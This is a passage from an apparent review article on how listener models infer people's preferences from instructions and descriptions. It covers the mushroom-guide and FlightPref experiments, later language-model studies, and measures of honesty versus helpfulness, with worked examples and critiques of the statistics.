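Every patch in the experiment held three mushrooms, but everyday choices, such as ordering from a restaurant menu, usually involve more options. In simulations with more mushrooms per patch, Sumers and colleagues found that the model speaker gives more instructions, because an instruction can always pick out the best option and a single description often can't. Checking whether people do the same would be a good test of the model, since the rule of thumb above gives no reason to expect it.

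Each guide had to send exactly one message, about one feature or one mushroom. Guides couldn't say "green ones are best, and avoid stripes", rank two features against each other, or warn a tourist off a particular mushroom without giving a number for its colour or texture. With a second message, a guide could address the present patch and future ones separately, which would remove much of the conflict between instructing and describing. The woman ordering lunch can do this by telling her assistant "get me the curry today, and in general I like spicy food."

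People who can write freely also say things that are not on such a menu. Colas and colleagues found that players passing on advice about a video game offered general strategies ("take time to look for safe patterns"), made comparisons with films, or said they had ended up confused. Their computational model learned less from these messages than from advice written by a model. A speaker model that covers only instructions and feature values assigns such remarks zero probability.

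The menus may matter most for the finding about honesty. "Spotted is +2" is false when spots are worth 1, and participants could check the true value with one click. Outside the experiment, hardly anyone states preferences in points. Someone who says that spotted mushrooms are "really good" may be exaggerating or may just talk that way, and there is no table to check the words against. People who wouldn't misstate a number might still exaggerate in words, and a listener model that expects the strict honesty of the mushroom guides would then overestimate how much they care.

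## The mushroom-guide experiment: what listeners recovered (2022)

The 99 guides produced 2,772 messages, each for a tourist who would visit one, two or four patches. Sumers and colleagues gave these messages to five model listeners and calculated how well each would then pick mushrooms. They concluded that their pragmatic listener "successfully recovers humans' reward functions".

### Five listeners

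The literal listener is the tourist that the speaker model imagines, who takes instructions and descriptions at face value.

The other four listeners are pragmatic. They start from every reward function that gives each of the six features a whole-number value from −2 to 2, which makes 15,625 functions, all equally likely. They then ask how probable the message would be from a guide with each function, looking at the same patch:

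L₁(w | s, u, H) ∝ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

The four listeners set the horizon H in this formula differently. One is given the tourist's itinerary. Two ignore the itinerary and assume H = 1 or H = 4 for everyone. Assuming H = 1 is meant to be cautious, because the message then reflects only the guide's ranking of the mushrooms in view, while H = 4 assumes the message will be useful elsewhere too.

The last listener treats the horizon as a second unknown. Bayes' rule works for a pair of unknowns just as it does for one:

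P(w, H | s, u) ∝ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

The two priors multiply because a tourist's itinerary has nothing to do with what mushrooms are worth. The listener only needs the reward function to choose mushrooms, so it adds up the probabilities of each function over all the horizons:

L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

In the researchers' demonstration of this listener, P(H) assigns equal probability to horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. Each pragmatic listener then calculates the average reward of every mushroom under its beliefs and chooses by softmax with β_L = 3, so it makes random mistakes, as the literal listener does.

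### What a message reveals

A smaller version of the problem can be worked out by hand. Suppose the listener knows that only one feature matters and that it is worth 2 points, but not whether it is "spotted" or "red". The guide is looking at a spotted red, a solid blue and a striped blue mushroom, has three possible messages, and is advising a tourist with a horizon of 1 or 4. With β = 3, the speaker formula gives these probabilities:

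| | "Take the spotted red one" | "Spotted is +2" | "Red is +2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots matter, H = 1 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Spots matter, H = 4 | 21% | 68% | 10% |
| Red matters, H = 1 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Red matters, H = 4 | 21% | 10% | 68% |

At H = 1, all three messages lead the tourist to the spotted red mushroom, so this guide has little reason to prefer one, even though one of the descriptions is false. At H = 4, the guide needs a message that also works elsewhere, and the true description is much better for that.

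If the listener is given H = 1, "Spotted is +2" provides no information about which feature matters, and the probability that spots matter stays at 50%. If it is given H = 4, that probability rises to 87%. A listener that has to infer the horizon adds up the two rows for each possibility and gets 70%. For this listener, the utterance also makes H = 4 slightly more likely than H = 1 (54%).

After the instruction, the listener assigns equal probability to spots and red at every horizon. But the instruction raises the probability of H = 1 to 61%, because guides with a short horizon give instructions more often.

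The full model behaves similarly in Sumers and colleagues' example. An instruction and a description can both send the tourist to the spotted red mushroom. The listener infers from the instruction that the horizon is probably short, but can't tell why that mushroom is good, whereas the description suggests a longer horizon and tells the listener that spots are valuable. The listener can also learn from a description about features the guide didn't mention. After hearing "green is +2", the listener thinks it unlikely that any texture is worth 2 or −2, because the guide would have had good reason to mention a texture that important.

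### What the listeners earned

The researchers scored each listener by its future reward over all 84 possible patches. The table adds three reference points from the same game.

| | Future reward | Share of full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 0 | 0% |
| Literal listener | 0.79 | 45% |
| Pragmatic, assumed H = 1 | 0.83 | 47% |
| Pragmatic, assumed H = 4 | 0.91 | 52% |
| Pragmatic, known H | 0.93 | 53% |
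| Pragmatic, inferred H | 0.94 | 54% |
| Literal listener always told "green is +2" | 1.28 | 73% |
| Knowing every value | 1.75 | 100% |

All four pragmatic listeners beat the literal one by a statistically significant margin. Their advantage was largest for messages to tourists with one patch to visit. But the best pragmatic listener earned much less than a literal listener would have if every guide had said "green is +2".

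That comparison is slightly unfair to the listeners. About a third of the messages were for tourists who would never see another patch, so their guides had no reason to say anything generally useful, but future reward counts what those messages would earn at all 84 patches. Listeners also had only the message to learn from, and one message about one feature could not reveal six values.

The order of the two listeners with an assumed horizon is more surprising. In Sumers and colleagues' workshop simulations, a listener that assumed a longer horizon than the speaker's did worse than the literal listener, which made H = 1 seem the cautious assumption. With human messages, however, assuming H = 4 gave most of the benefit of inferring the horizon, while assuming H = 1 gave little. The small example suggests that this is because a listener that assumes H = 1 models guides as saying anything that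 works at the present patch, so it disregards much of what they say about features. Since most messages are descriptions and nearly all of them are true, that listener loses accurate information.

### Better with instructions, worse with descriptions

Reasoning about the speaker helped the listener with instructions but made it slightly worse on descriptions, which were more than half of the messages. Compared with the literal listener, the listener that infers the horizon scored an average of 0.42 points higher on the 1,203 instructions and 0.07 points lower on the 1,569 descriptions.

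The pragmatic listener does better with instructions because it infers the value of features from them. Suppose that only spots matter in the small example, and a tourist who was told "take the spotted red one" reaches a patch with a spotted blue, a solid blue and a striped green mushroom. The literal listener can't find the named mushroom, so it picks at random and earns 0.67 points on average. The pragmatic listener estimates that spots are worth 1 point on average, so it usually takes the spotted mushroom and earns 1.82.

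But a literal listener is a weak baseline, because it draws no conclusions from an instruction. A simple rule with no speaker model does better. If the named mushroom isn't there, the rule takes one with the same colour or texture, and it picks at random only if there is none. When the instruction names a mushroom worth R points, the literal listener scores R/4 on average and the rule scores 0.46R. Guides named the spotted green mushroom, worth 3 points, in 43% of their instructions, and nearly always named one worth 1 or 2 in the rest. On those instructions, the rule would score roughly 0.40 to 0.52 points more than the literal listener, so it might well match or beat the pragmatic listener's gain of 0.42.

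This comparison somewhat favours the rule, since it never makes the random mistakes that the softmax causes. The rule also depends on someone noticing that rewards in this game come from separate features. The pragmatic listener derives much the same behaviour from a general principle, and it could adapt to other sets of messages without a new rule. Still, the experiment doesn't show that listeners need a model of the speaker to learn from instructions.

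A plausible cause of the loss on descriptions is that the model speaker chooses what to say without regard to whether it is true, so a listener built on it doesn't treat descriptions as fully reliable. After "spotted is +1", it still assigns a substantial probability to spots being worth 2. Real guides almost always told the truth, so the literal listener did well by assuming their descriptions were true.

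In the small example, a literal listener, which knows the guide is truthful, would be certain that spots matter after hearing "Spotted is +2". The pragmatic listener that infers the horizon is only 70% sure, because a guide at H = 1 would have said the same thing if red mattered instead. Because of this doubt, it earns an average of 1.81 at a later patch with a spotted blue, a solid red and a solid blue mushroom, while the literal listener earns 1.99.

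Sumers and colleagues concluded that people's honesty would justify stronger inferences. But they did not test a listener that accounts for honesty, such as one built on the mixed speaker from their 2023 experiments, on the 2022 messages, so nobody knows how much of the loss it would remove. The loss averaged 0.07 but varied a lot between descriptions (standard deviation 0.22), so pragmatic inference probably helped with some of them. A listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have scored about 0.98 overall, higher than any listener in the study.

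### Why inferring the horizon beat knowing it

The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.011 points more than the one that was given it (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.017). Extra information shouldn't lower a listener's score, so Sumers and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was misspecified, since they had controlled the horizon but participants didn't follow the theory perfectly.

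The missing concern for truth may also explain this result. Suppose a guide truthfully tells a one-patch tourist that "Spotted is +2". The listener model that is given the horizon assumes that such a guide doesn't care about truth, so its confidence in the statement stays at 50%. The model that has to infer the horizon allows for the possibility that the guide had later patches in mind, so its confidence rises to 70%. It is therefore more accurate about the mushrooms, even though it is wrong about the itinerary. For a tourist with four patches, the advantage reverses, and confidence is 87% when the horizon is known and 70% when it is inferred. If this explanation is right, the gap in the experiment should come mainly from descriptions given to one-patch tourists, which could be checked using the published data.

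Guides also differed in ways the itinerary didn't capture. A few gave only instructions or only descriptions, whatever the tourist's plans. The stated horizon is a poor predictor of how these guides chose their words, so a listener that doesn't assume a single horizon is less likely to misinterpret them.

The result doesn't necessarily mean the speaker model was misspecified. Even with a perfect speaker model, extra information is only sure to help on average over all the reward functions the listener considers possible, and only if the listener uses its beliefs optimally, which a softmax doesn't. This experiment used only one reward function, and for a single function the less informed listener can do better.

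The gap between the two listeners is also too small to matter much in practice, and it depends on β. At β = 1 the listener that knew the horizon did better, 0.87 to 0.85. They were level at β = 2, and from β = 3 upwards the listener that inferred the horizon did better by 0.01 or 0.02. A listener can therefore do about as well without being told the horizon, which is useful because real assistants rarely know how far ahead someone was thinking.

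### Advice combined with experience

A tourist who keeps picking mushrooms will eventually learn their values without a guide. To find out what advice adds, the researchers simulated learners that made 25 choices and saw the reward from each. They measured regret, the total reward lost by not always taking the best mushroom in the patch.

The learners used Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against taking what already looks good. At each patch, the learner draws one set of weights at random from its current beliefs and takes the mushroom that would be best if those weights were true. It then observes a noisy reward and updates its beliefs by Bayesian regression. The draws vary widely at first, so the learner tries many kinds of mushroom, then settles on the good ones as its beliefs narrow.

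The weights start with a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5. To include advice from a pragmatic listener, the learner draws at least 100 sets of weights instead of one, then picks among them in proportion to the probability the listener gave each set after hearing the message. The researchers ran this five times for every message, for a total of 13,860 runs per listener.

| Advice | Regret after 25 choices |
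|---|---|
| None | 12.14 |
| Literal listener | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumed H = 1 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumed H = 4 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, inferred H | 9.55 |
| Pragmatic, known H | 9.42 |

A tourist who chose at random for 25 patches would lose about 44 points, so even the learner without advice does well. A single message reduces that learner's regret by up to 22%, and literal interpretation provides 70% of that reduction. A tourist who followed the best listener for all 25 patches without learning anything further would lose about 20 points, more than one who learned from experience but never spoke to a guide. Sumers and colleagues note that they chose the simulation's settings arbitrarily, and that advice would help more if rewards were noisier and so harder to learn from.

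The literal learner also has an avoidable handicap. If its guide names a mushroom, it takes that mushroom at every patch where it grows, even after learning that another one is better. For example, a learner told to take the spotted red mushroom ignores green ones beside it worth 2 or 3 points, and so loses about 6 points over 25 choices. The researchers acknowledge that 57% of the instructions named something other than the best kind of mushroom, and that a more flexible way to follow them would avoid the problem. A learner that treated the instruction as a suggestion, and dropped it after finding something better, would be a fairer comparison.

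On this measure, the listener that knew the horizon did better than the one that inferred it (p = 0.03), the reverse of the result for future reward. The researchers think the listener that infers the horizon stays more uncertain about the rewards and so explores more. The difference is 0.13 points over 25 choices, and the p-value depends partly on how many simulations they ran, so neither listener is convincingly better.

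### Does the listener recover reward functions?

The listener got 54% of the way from guessing to full knowledge, which is too little to say it "recovers" what people want. It did get more useful information from people's messages than a listener that takes them literally. The improvement comes from instructions, where the literal baseline is weak.

The researchers measured what the listener earned but did not report how close its estimated weights were to the true ones. A listener can choose well even when its estimate of the preferences is wrong, as in the example from Gleave and colleagues.

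In this game, though, there is a good case for measuring reward. If the three textures were worth 2, 1 and 0 instead of 1, 0 and −1, every mushroom would gain one point and every choice would stay the same. An estimate with those values would be 1.7 away from the true weights, more than half as far as an estimate of 0 for everything, yet a tourist using it would choose just as well as with the true weights. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that exact recovery can be impossible in a different problem, and similarly aims for a reward function that preserves behaviour. Future reward also covers every patch the game can produce, so a listener can't score well by understanding only the patch that the guide saw.

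This justifies the measure but not the claim, because the listener's score on the measure is modest. *STARC* (2023), a paper on comparing reward functions, argues for judging a loss of reward as a share of the range between the best and worst possible behaviour. Here that range runs from −1.75 to 1.75. The best pragmatic listener falls short of the maximum by 23% of the range, the literal listener by 27% and random choice by 50%.

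The researchers could have used both kinds of measure. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) evaluates a learner by both its weights and the regret of its decisions, and proves that in its setting a small error in the weights limits the regret. The mushroom listener already assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, so reporting the errors in its inferred weights would have taken little extra work.

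The researchers tried whole numbers from 1 to 10 for β and kept β = 3 because it gave the best results for the listeners with known and inferred horizons. They used the same 2,772 messages to choose β and to report the scores, which normally inflates the result. However, tuning can't explain why these two listeners beat the literal one, because they did so at every value tried. The listener with a known horizon scored between 0.87 and 0.93, and the one that inferred it scored between 0.85 and 0.94, while the literal listener scored 0.79. At β = 10, which the researchers had used in their simulations before collecting any human data, the scores were 0.89 and 0.91. Tuning does affect the size of the advantage and which of the two listeners scores higher.

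Like the speaker tests, the listener tests treat all messages as independent, although each person supplied 28. In the worst case, all of a person's messages would give the same result, and the t-statistics would have to be divided by the square root of 28. For inferring the horizon versus listening literally, t would then fall from 23.4 to 4.4, still far beyond chance. For inferring versus knowing the horizon, t would fall from 4.2 to 0.8, and a correlation of only about 0.13 between each person's messages would make that difference non-significant.

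The harder problem is that every guide had the same reward function. Shuffling the labels between participants didn't test the listener model on new preferences, because the researchers converted the answers back to one standard labelling, and the model treats all labels alike anyway.

In this one function, colours matter twice as much as textures, and the average mushroom is worth 0, which is also the listener's starting guess. After "green is +2", the listener correctly infers that no texture is worth 2 or −2. If textures mattered as much as colours, this inference would be wrong, and the listener would underrate textures at every patch.

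Only the listener's β was fitted to this reward function. The listener started with all 15,625 possible reward functions equally likely, so it had no built-in assumption that colours mattered more. Its success is therefore some evidence that the method would work for other preferences. But people may talk differently when their preferences are different. Someone who likes two colours equally, or dislikes nearly everything, might rely more on instructions or choose less informative descriptions. To test this, researchers would have to give different guides different reward functions, as Lin and colleagues did with flights.

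## Flight booking: preferences inferred from free text over several turns (2022 onward)

Lin and colleagues published their flight-booking study in the same year as the mushroom study. They gave customers a new reward function for every game and let them type whatever they liked, whereas the mushroom guides all had the same reward function and picked their messages from a menu. Each customer also played several rounds with the same assistant, so a listener model could improve its estimate of the customer's reward function as more messages came in.

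### The FlightPref game

The researchers paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with one playing a customer and the other a new personal assistant. Each pair played six games of six rounds. Each flight had eight features. Four were for the airline (American, Delta, JetBlue or Southwest), and the others were the price, the number of stops, the length of the longest stop and the time between arrival and a meeting. For each game, the customer received eight weights drawn at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so there were 390,625 possible reward functions.

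In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer described the best one. In each later round they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either book one or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking for another description lost 20. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds. They were also told to hope that the assistant would eventually book flights without their help.

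The 813 games produced 2,568 messages. Some only identified a flight ("jetblue one"), and others listed likes and dislikes at length. Many, such as "one stop that is short", did a bit of both.

### A speaker in two parts

Lin and colleagues' speaker model mixes two ways of talking:

S₁(u | w, s) = α · P_action(u | w, s) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | w)

Here, s is the set of flights on offer. In the action part, the customer finds the best flight under the weights w and chooses words that would lead a listener to book it. In the reward part, the customer describes the weights and ignores the flights. α is the share of the action part, so a customer with α = 1 thinks only about the present booking.

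Both the action part and the reward part depend on networks trained on the customers' messages using BERT, an early language model. One network learned to pick the flight a message refers to, and the action part works backwards from it to infer the customer's preferences. Another learned which messages go with which preference weights. Nobody labelled the messages as choosing a flight or describing preferences, so the model estimated this during training and made the messages that seemed to describe preferences count for more in the reward part.

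Lin and colleagues used short messages from other customers as the list of things a customer could have said instead. They left out messages containing digits, because a remark like "i like the flight that is $64" makes little sense when no flight costs $64.

The horizon speaker from the mushroom study chooses what to say based on how much the listener will earn. The reward part of the flight model instead reproduces the words that people with similar weights used. This approach can capture habits that no theory predicted, such as the mushroom guides' honesty, but it needs training data from the same task and doesn't explain the habits.

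The researchers also tried a version of the reward part that chose words to improve a listener's estimate of the weights, but this didn't help. Working backwards from a listener helped only with the action part, where it did better than learning the speaker directly from messages.

The two models also combine present and future differently. The horizon speaker gives each message a single score for both, so it favors messages that are fairly good for each. The flight speaker in effect picks at random, before each message, whether to identify a flight or describe the user's tastes.

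### "I'd like the JetBlue flight"

A small example shows what each part adds. Suppose a customer is choosing between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight. The customer either likes JetBlue (weight 1) or doesn't care about it (0), and mildly prefers either expensive flights (0.5) or cheap ones (−0.5). That makes four equally likely customers. Three of them would choose the JetBlue flight, and the one who prefers cheap flights and doesn't care about JetBlue would choose Delta.

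A customer who only wants to identify the JetBlue flight calls it "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight" equally often. A customer who is describing preferences mentions each one in proportion to its size, so someone who likes JetBlue names it two-thirds of the time and otherwise mentions the price. With α = 0.5, the three listeners conclude:

| | Action-only | Reward-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
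| After "the JetBlue flight": likes JetBlue | 67% | 100% | 82% |
| After "the JetBlue flight": prefers expensive flights | 67% | 50% | 59% |
| After "the expensive flight": likes JetBlue | 67% | 25% | 47% |
| After "the expensive flight": prefers expensive flights | 67% | 100% | 82% |

The action-only listener infers the same preferences from both sentences, because both refer to the same flight. The reward-only listener uses the wording but infers too much from it. After "the JetBlue flight", it concludes with certainty that the customer likes JetBlue, although the customer may have named the airline only to identify the flight. The combined listener gives some probability to both possibilities.

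A listener model that ignores wording may still infer the wrong preferences after observing more choices. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a traveller, Alice, who wants cheap, non-stop, daytime flights and cares most about avoiding stops. She first chooses a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Later she chooses a non-stop night flight costing 8 over a one-stop night flight costing 5 and a one-stop day flight costing 7. Reward weights of 1 for cost, 2 for flying at night and 0 for stops reproduce both choices, but they wrongly imply that she likes expensive night flights and doesn't care about stops. If she had asked for "the non-stop one", her wording would have helped a great deal by indicating that stops mattered to her.

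### Accuracy on new flights

The researchers replayed the recorded games to each listener model, which updated its beliefs after every message. They then measured how often the model's estimated weights identified the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three flights. The scores are averages over all rounds, including the first, when the model had received only one message.

| Listener | Held-out accuracy |
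|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% |
| Action-only | 52.8% |
| Reward-only | 57.8% |
| Combined, α = 0.5 | 59.1% |
| Knows one weight exactly | 43.0% |
| Knows two weights exactly | 51.5% |
| Knows three weights exactly | 60.2% |
| Knows four weights exactly | 64.7% |

The combined listener scored 59.1%, almost as well as a model given three of the eight weights exactly and no information about the rest. That is better than it looks, since even a model given half the weights scored only 64.7%. But the given weights were selected at random, while customers tended to mention the ones they felt most strongly about. The listener may therefore have had less information than three exact weights provide, but about weights that mattered more.

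Lin and colleagues emphasise a 12% relative improvement, which is the combined listener's 6.3-point lead over the action-only listener. The combined listener leads the reward-only listener by only 1.3 points, though this difference is statistically significant in a paired test. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from modelling how people describe their preferences, and adding the flights they were looking at contributes little on average.

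A less prominent comparison gives better evidence for pragmatic inference. The researchers used the scores from the network behind the reward part to infer the weights directly from a message, without considering what else the customer might have said. This method was 53.6% accurate, and a network trained to make the direct inference was 52.7% accurate. The fairer comparison is with the reward-only listener, which uses the same information and scored 57.8%, though the paper compares these figures with the combined listener's 59.1%. Modelling the speaker therefore improved accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points. The baselines here were also stronger than the mushroom study's literal listener, which learned nothing general from an instruction.

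The researchers kept the 91 highest-scoring games, 11% of the total, for evaluation, so all of these results come from unusually favourable conversations. Since asking for help reduced the score and wrong bookings reduced it more, these tended to be games in which the assistant needed few messages and guessed well from them. The assistant was probably just lucky in some, but the customers should on average have explained themselves better than most. The selection could also favour the reward part, because a clear statement of preferences lets an assistant manage alone. It is unknown how the listeners would do with a typical customer.

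There is no human score to compare them with either. The human assistants faced only the next set of flights, not 1,000.

### From the first message to the sixth

The researchers also measured weight distance, the gap between the estimated and true weights, after each message. Estimating every weight as 0 gives a typical distance of 2 in this game, and knowing three weights exactly reduces it to about 1.6. The combined listener was clearly more accurate than the action-only listener at every point. It was about as accurate as the reward-only listener or somewhat more so, and the difference became significant only after five or more messages.

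Early on, a customer's words are more informative than their choices, because the words reveal their strongest preferences, while a single choice among three flights is consistent with a huge number of reward functions. Later, customers tend to repeat themselves, but each new choice can still provide information about features they never mention. In one example, a customer talked about price and stops, and the listener inferred from the flight they chose that they also liked arriving well before the meeting.

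Choices alone would identify the reward function slowly. If each choice ruled out two-thirds of the remaining reward functions, six choices would still leave more than 500 of the original 390,625. The evidence about late rounds is also limited. There were fewer than 25 cases each for five and six messages, so the researchers had to combine them.

The action part helped less than it could have because the listener misunderstood some messages. The network that identified the flight was right only 74% of the time, and each mistake made the listener learn from a flight the customer didn't want. When the researchers skipped the rounds with mistakes, the combined listener's lead over the reward-only one grew to 6 points after six messages. An app could get the same benefit by letting customers click on the flight they want as well as describe it.

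### Which kind of message is it?

Lin and colleagues also tested an oracle that used either the action-only or the reward-only listener in each round, whichever was more accurate. Its accuracy was 62.9%, nearly 4 points above the combined listener's, and they concluded that a better way of combining the evidence could improve results.

Some improvement seems possible, but 62.9% is too high an estimate of how much could come from recognising the kind of message, because the oracle chooses between the listeners after seeing their scores. Even if the two listeners were equally good and differed only by luck, picking the better one each time would beat both.

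Among the messages on which the listeners differed most, the distinction between instructions and descriptions also doesn't fully explain which listener did better. The reward-only listener was far better on a long message about avoiding Delta and American, as one would expect. But the action-only listener was 37 points better on "the cheaper the better", which states a preference rather than naming a flight. That message covers only one of the eight features, whereas the flight it leads to provides clues about all eight. The weight a listener gives to the action and reward parts would need to depend on how much a message leaves out as well as how it is phrased.

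The model fixes α at 0.5, which gives both parts equal weight in every message. This is hard to justify in a six-round game, where the horizon speaker would give the present booking a sixth of the weight in the first round and all of it in the last. The training procedure also estimated how often people describe their preferences, and that estimate would have been a natural starting point for choosing α.

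Fixing α limits what we can conclude about speakers more than it affects the listener's score. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether the mixture predicts customers' messages better than either part alone, or whether another α would predict them better. A likelihood test would have been straightforward, since the customers' weights and messages were both recorded. They showed that assuming this speaker helps a listener, but Milli and Dragan's example shows why that doesn't establish how people speak.

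### Later studies with assigned preferences

Researchers have reused the messages and, more often, the booking task. The later studies described here changed the features, the evidence or the measure, so their scores can't be compared directly with 59.1%.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, used the original messages for 20 of the reward functions. They had GPT-4 list the features that mattered in each description and assumed that the customer didn't care about the others when making that choice. Suppose a customer prefers a cheap JetBlue flight to an expensive Delta one and mentions only JetBlue. The method then adds an artificial comparison in which the customer prefers an expensive JetBlue flight to a cheap Delta one.

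With these extra comparisons and questions about individual features, the learner reached an accurate reward function from fewer examples than one trained only on which flight the customer preferred. This is a little surprising because four out of five weights in FlightPref aren't zero, so most of the features a customer leaves out matter. The artificial comparison can still be correct if the customer cares more about JetBlue than about price. The study also tests less language understanding than the original, since the learner was told which flight was best and needed the words only to find out why.

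Peng and colleagues got similar results in a mushroom task with 36 participants and six reward functions. The six functions provide some of the variety of preferences that the 2022 mushroom experiment lacked, although Peng's participants compared pairs of mushrooms instead of advising a tourist.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed the customer's words. In each of five rounds, their assistant recommends one of three flights, then sees which one a simulated customer chose. Flights have only four features (departure time, duration, stops and price), which leaves 624 possible customers, so the researchers could calculate the ideal listener exactly by starting with all 624 and ruling out those who would have chosen differently.

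After five rounds, this ideal listener's accuracy on new flights approached 80%, and language models trained to imitate it were only slightly less accurate. Lin and colleagues' listener had a much harder task, so these scores don't show that the ideal listener or its imitators are better. Here, five choices that each ruled out two-thirds of the candidates would leave only two or three of the 624 customers. The simulated customers also never made a mistake, and the assistant never had to work out which flight they meant.

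The untrained language models improved little after the first round. The 720 people who played the assistant did improve, but they also fell well short of the ideal listener. Training models on the ideal listener's guesses worked better than training them on the customers' actual choices, even though the guesses were often wrong. A likely reason is that nobody can know a customer's tastes in the first round, so the customer's choice depends partly on preferences not yet revealed. The ideal guess depends only on what the assistant has seen so far, so a model can learn to reproduce it.

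In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared these models' recommendations with the estimates of the customer's preferences that simple decoders could read from their internal activity. The model trained on ideal guesses agreed with the ideal listener's recommendations 84% of the time, and the one trained on customers' choices did so 69% of the time. The estimates decoded from the second model contained more information than the model used in its recommendations. A test based only on choices can therefore underrate how well a listener has recovered someone's preferences, as well as overrate it in the way Gleave and colleagues described. The main results are for Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the best current models.

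*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) uses a similar four-feature task. Its models write several competing guesses about a customer's hidden preferences and revise them as they see more choices.

Human assistants in FlightPref could ask for another message when they were unsure, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language models a similar option. Their version restores the eight features and shows the model five earlier choices. Before recommending a flight, the model can ask closed questions, each of which has a cost. It asks only if

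expected reward after the answer − expected reward now > cost of asking

In the JetBlue example, suppose the combined listener has received "the JetBlue flight" and must now choose between an expensive and a cheap Delta flight. It assigns a 59% probability to the customer preferring expensive flights, so booking the expensive one has an expected reward of 0.09. Asking about price first would let it book the right flight either way, which raises the expected reward to 0.29. This gain of 0.2 exceeds a penalty of 0.05 for asking, one of the values used in the study, so the listener should ask. Across flights and three other tasks, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

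The latest travel tests use natural language again, but they often score the booking instead of the inferred preferences. In an episode from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a simulated traveller wanted the cheapest suitable flight and hotel for a trip to Florence. The assistant, GPT-6 Luna, searched the catalogue and named one of each, but earned no reward because it left the choice to the traveller and never recorded a booking.

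## Language models as speakers and listeners (2023–2026)

Many recent tests of preference communication use a language model as the assistant, and often another as the customer. A language model can read and write any sentence, so researchers no longer need the menus and synonym lists that limited the earlier experiments. But assumptions that used to be visible in a formula are now in a prompt or in the model's training, where they are harder to find and change.

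### What the language model replaces

The speaker formula compares each utterance with everything else the person could have said, and a language model can list those alternatives. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent in which a language model proposes several utterances and separate calls to the model score them. The result still depends on which utterances are on the list. In the lunch example, removing "I like both" made the pragmatic listener less sure. The same thing would happen if the language model didn't propose that sentence, and nobody would notice without reading the list.

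An instruction in the prompt can also replace a term in the formula. In the reference game of *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024), the RSA speaker divides the literal listener's probability by the length of the utterance, so doubling the length halves the score when the rationality parameter is 1. The language model playing the same game is instead told to use as few words as possible, and nobody knows how strongly that instruction penalises a second word.

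The literal listener's job is to say what a sentence means for the weights. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, gave this job to a language model in a system that learns from spoken remarks and simultaneous nudges to a steering wheel or robot arm. The model reads a remark such as "Stay away from the cones!" and returns the features it concerns, a change μ for each weight and a confidence. For each feature, the system then computes

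new weight = old weight + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · σ² + 1)

Here ΔΦ is how much the nudge changed the feature, σ² is small when the model is confident about the remark, and Λ sets how strongly the system keeps the weight near its old value. With ΔΦ = 0.5, μ = 2 and Λ = 1, the weight rises by 1.86 when the model is confident (σ² = 0.1) and by 0.64 when it is unsure (σ² = 10).

This method handles wording that no programmer would have listed. When a participant said "coin" instead of "cone", the system still interpreted the word correctly because the model's prompt described the scene. But the formula assumes that μ is right on average and that the confidence reflects how accurate μ is. The 2020 teaching programs had a similar weakness, since they converted a cheerful tone into +13 points, although anyone could look up that conversion.

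The most radical replacement is the whole speaker:

L₁(w | u) ∝ P(u | a person who wants w) · P(w)

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) gets the first factor by having a language model play a person with each candidate goal. Suppose the woman types "something with a kick please". The model might give that exact sentence a probability of one in a million if she loves spice and one in four million if she loves vegetables. With equal priors, the listener then assigns an 80% probability to her loving spice. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so they can both be tiny. A language model's probabilities add up to 1 over all possible texts, so the modeller doesn't need a list of alternatives.

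Using a language model as the speaker means giving up a theory of why people say what they say. The horizon speaker is based on a claim about why people switch from instructions to descriptions, which the mushroom data could contradict. A language model that makes the same switch may have picked it up from text, without anyone being able to say what goal explains it. Researchers can still test whether its probabilities match what people say.

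*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) reports an early test of a listener like this. Its utterance model was a language model with seven examples in the prompt, and the researchers varied only one setting, how reliably the people in the scenes pursued their goals. The listener's inferences correlated well with those of human observers, and a version that ignored the instructions did worse. As in the reference games, though, the listener was judged against what other people inferred.

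### Honesty and helpfulness in the models of 2024

Liu and colleagues ran both 2023 mushroom experiments on seven language models. In the first, a model playing the guide chose among the 30 possible messages, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. The researchers then fitted the mixed speaker's λ, which is higher when the speaker gives more weight to usefulness relative to truth.

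| | λ, answering directly | λ, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 |

People given neutral instructions had a λ of 0.55 in this task. Plain Llama 2 and Mixtral had almost exactly the same λ, but this is weak evidence that they talked like people unless their choices were also about as random as people's. Versions of these models trained further on human ratings were both more truthful and more helpful. Since λ only describes the trade-off between these two goals, an improvement on both probably means that the plain models were choosing more at random.

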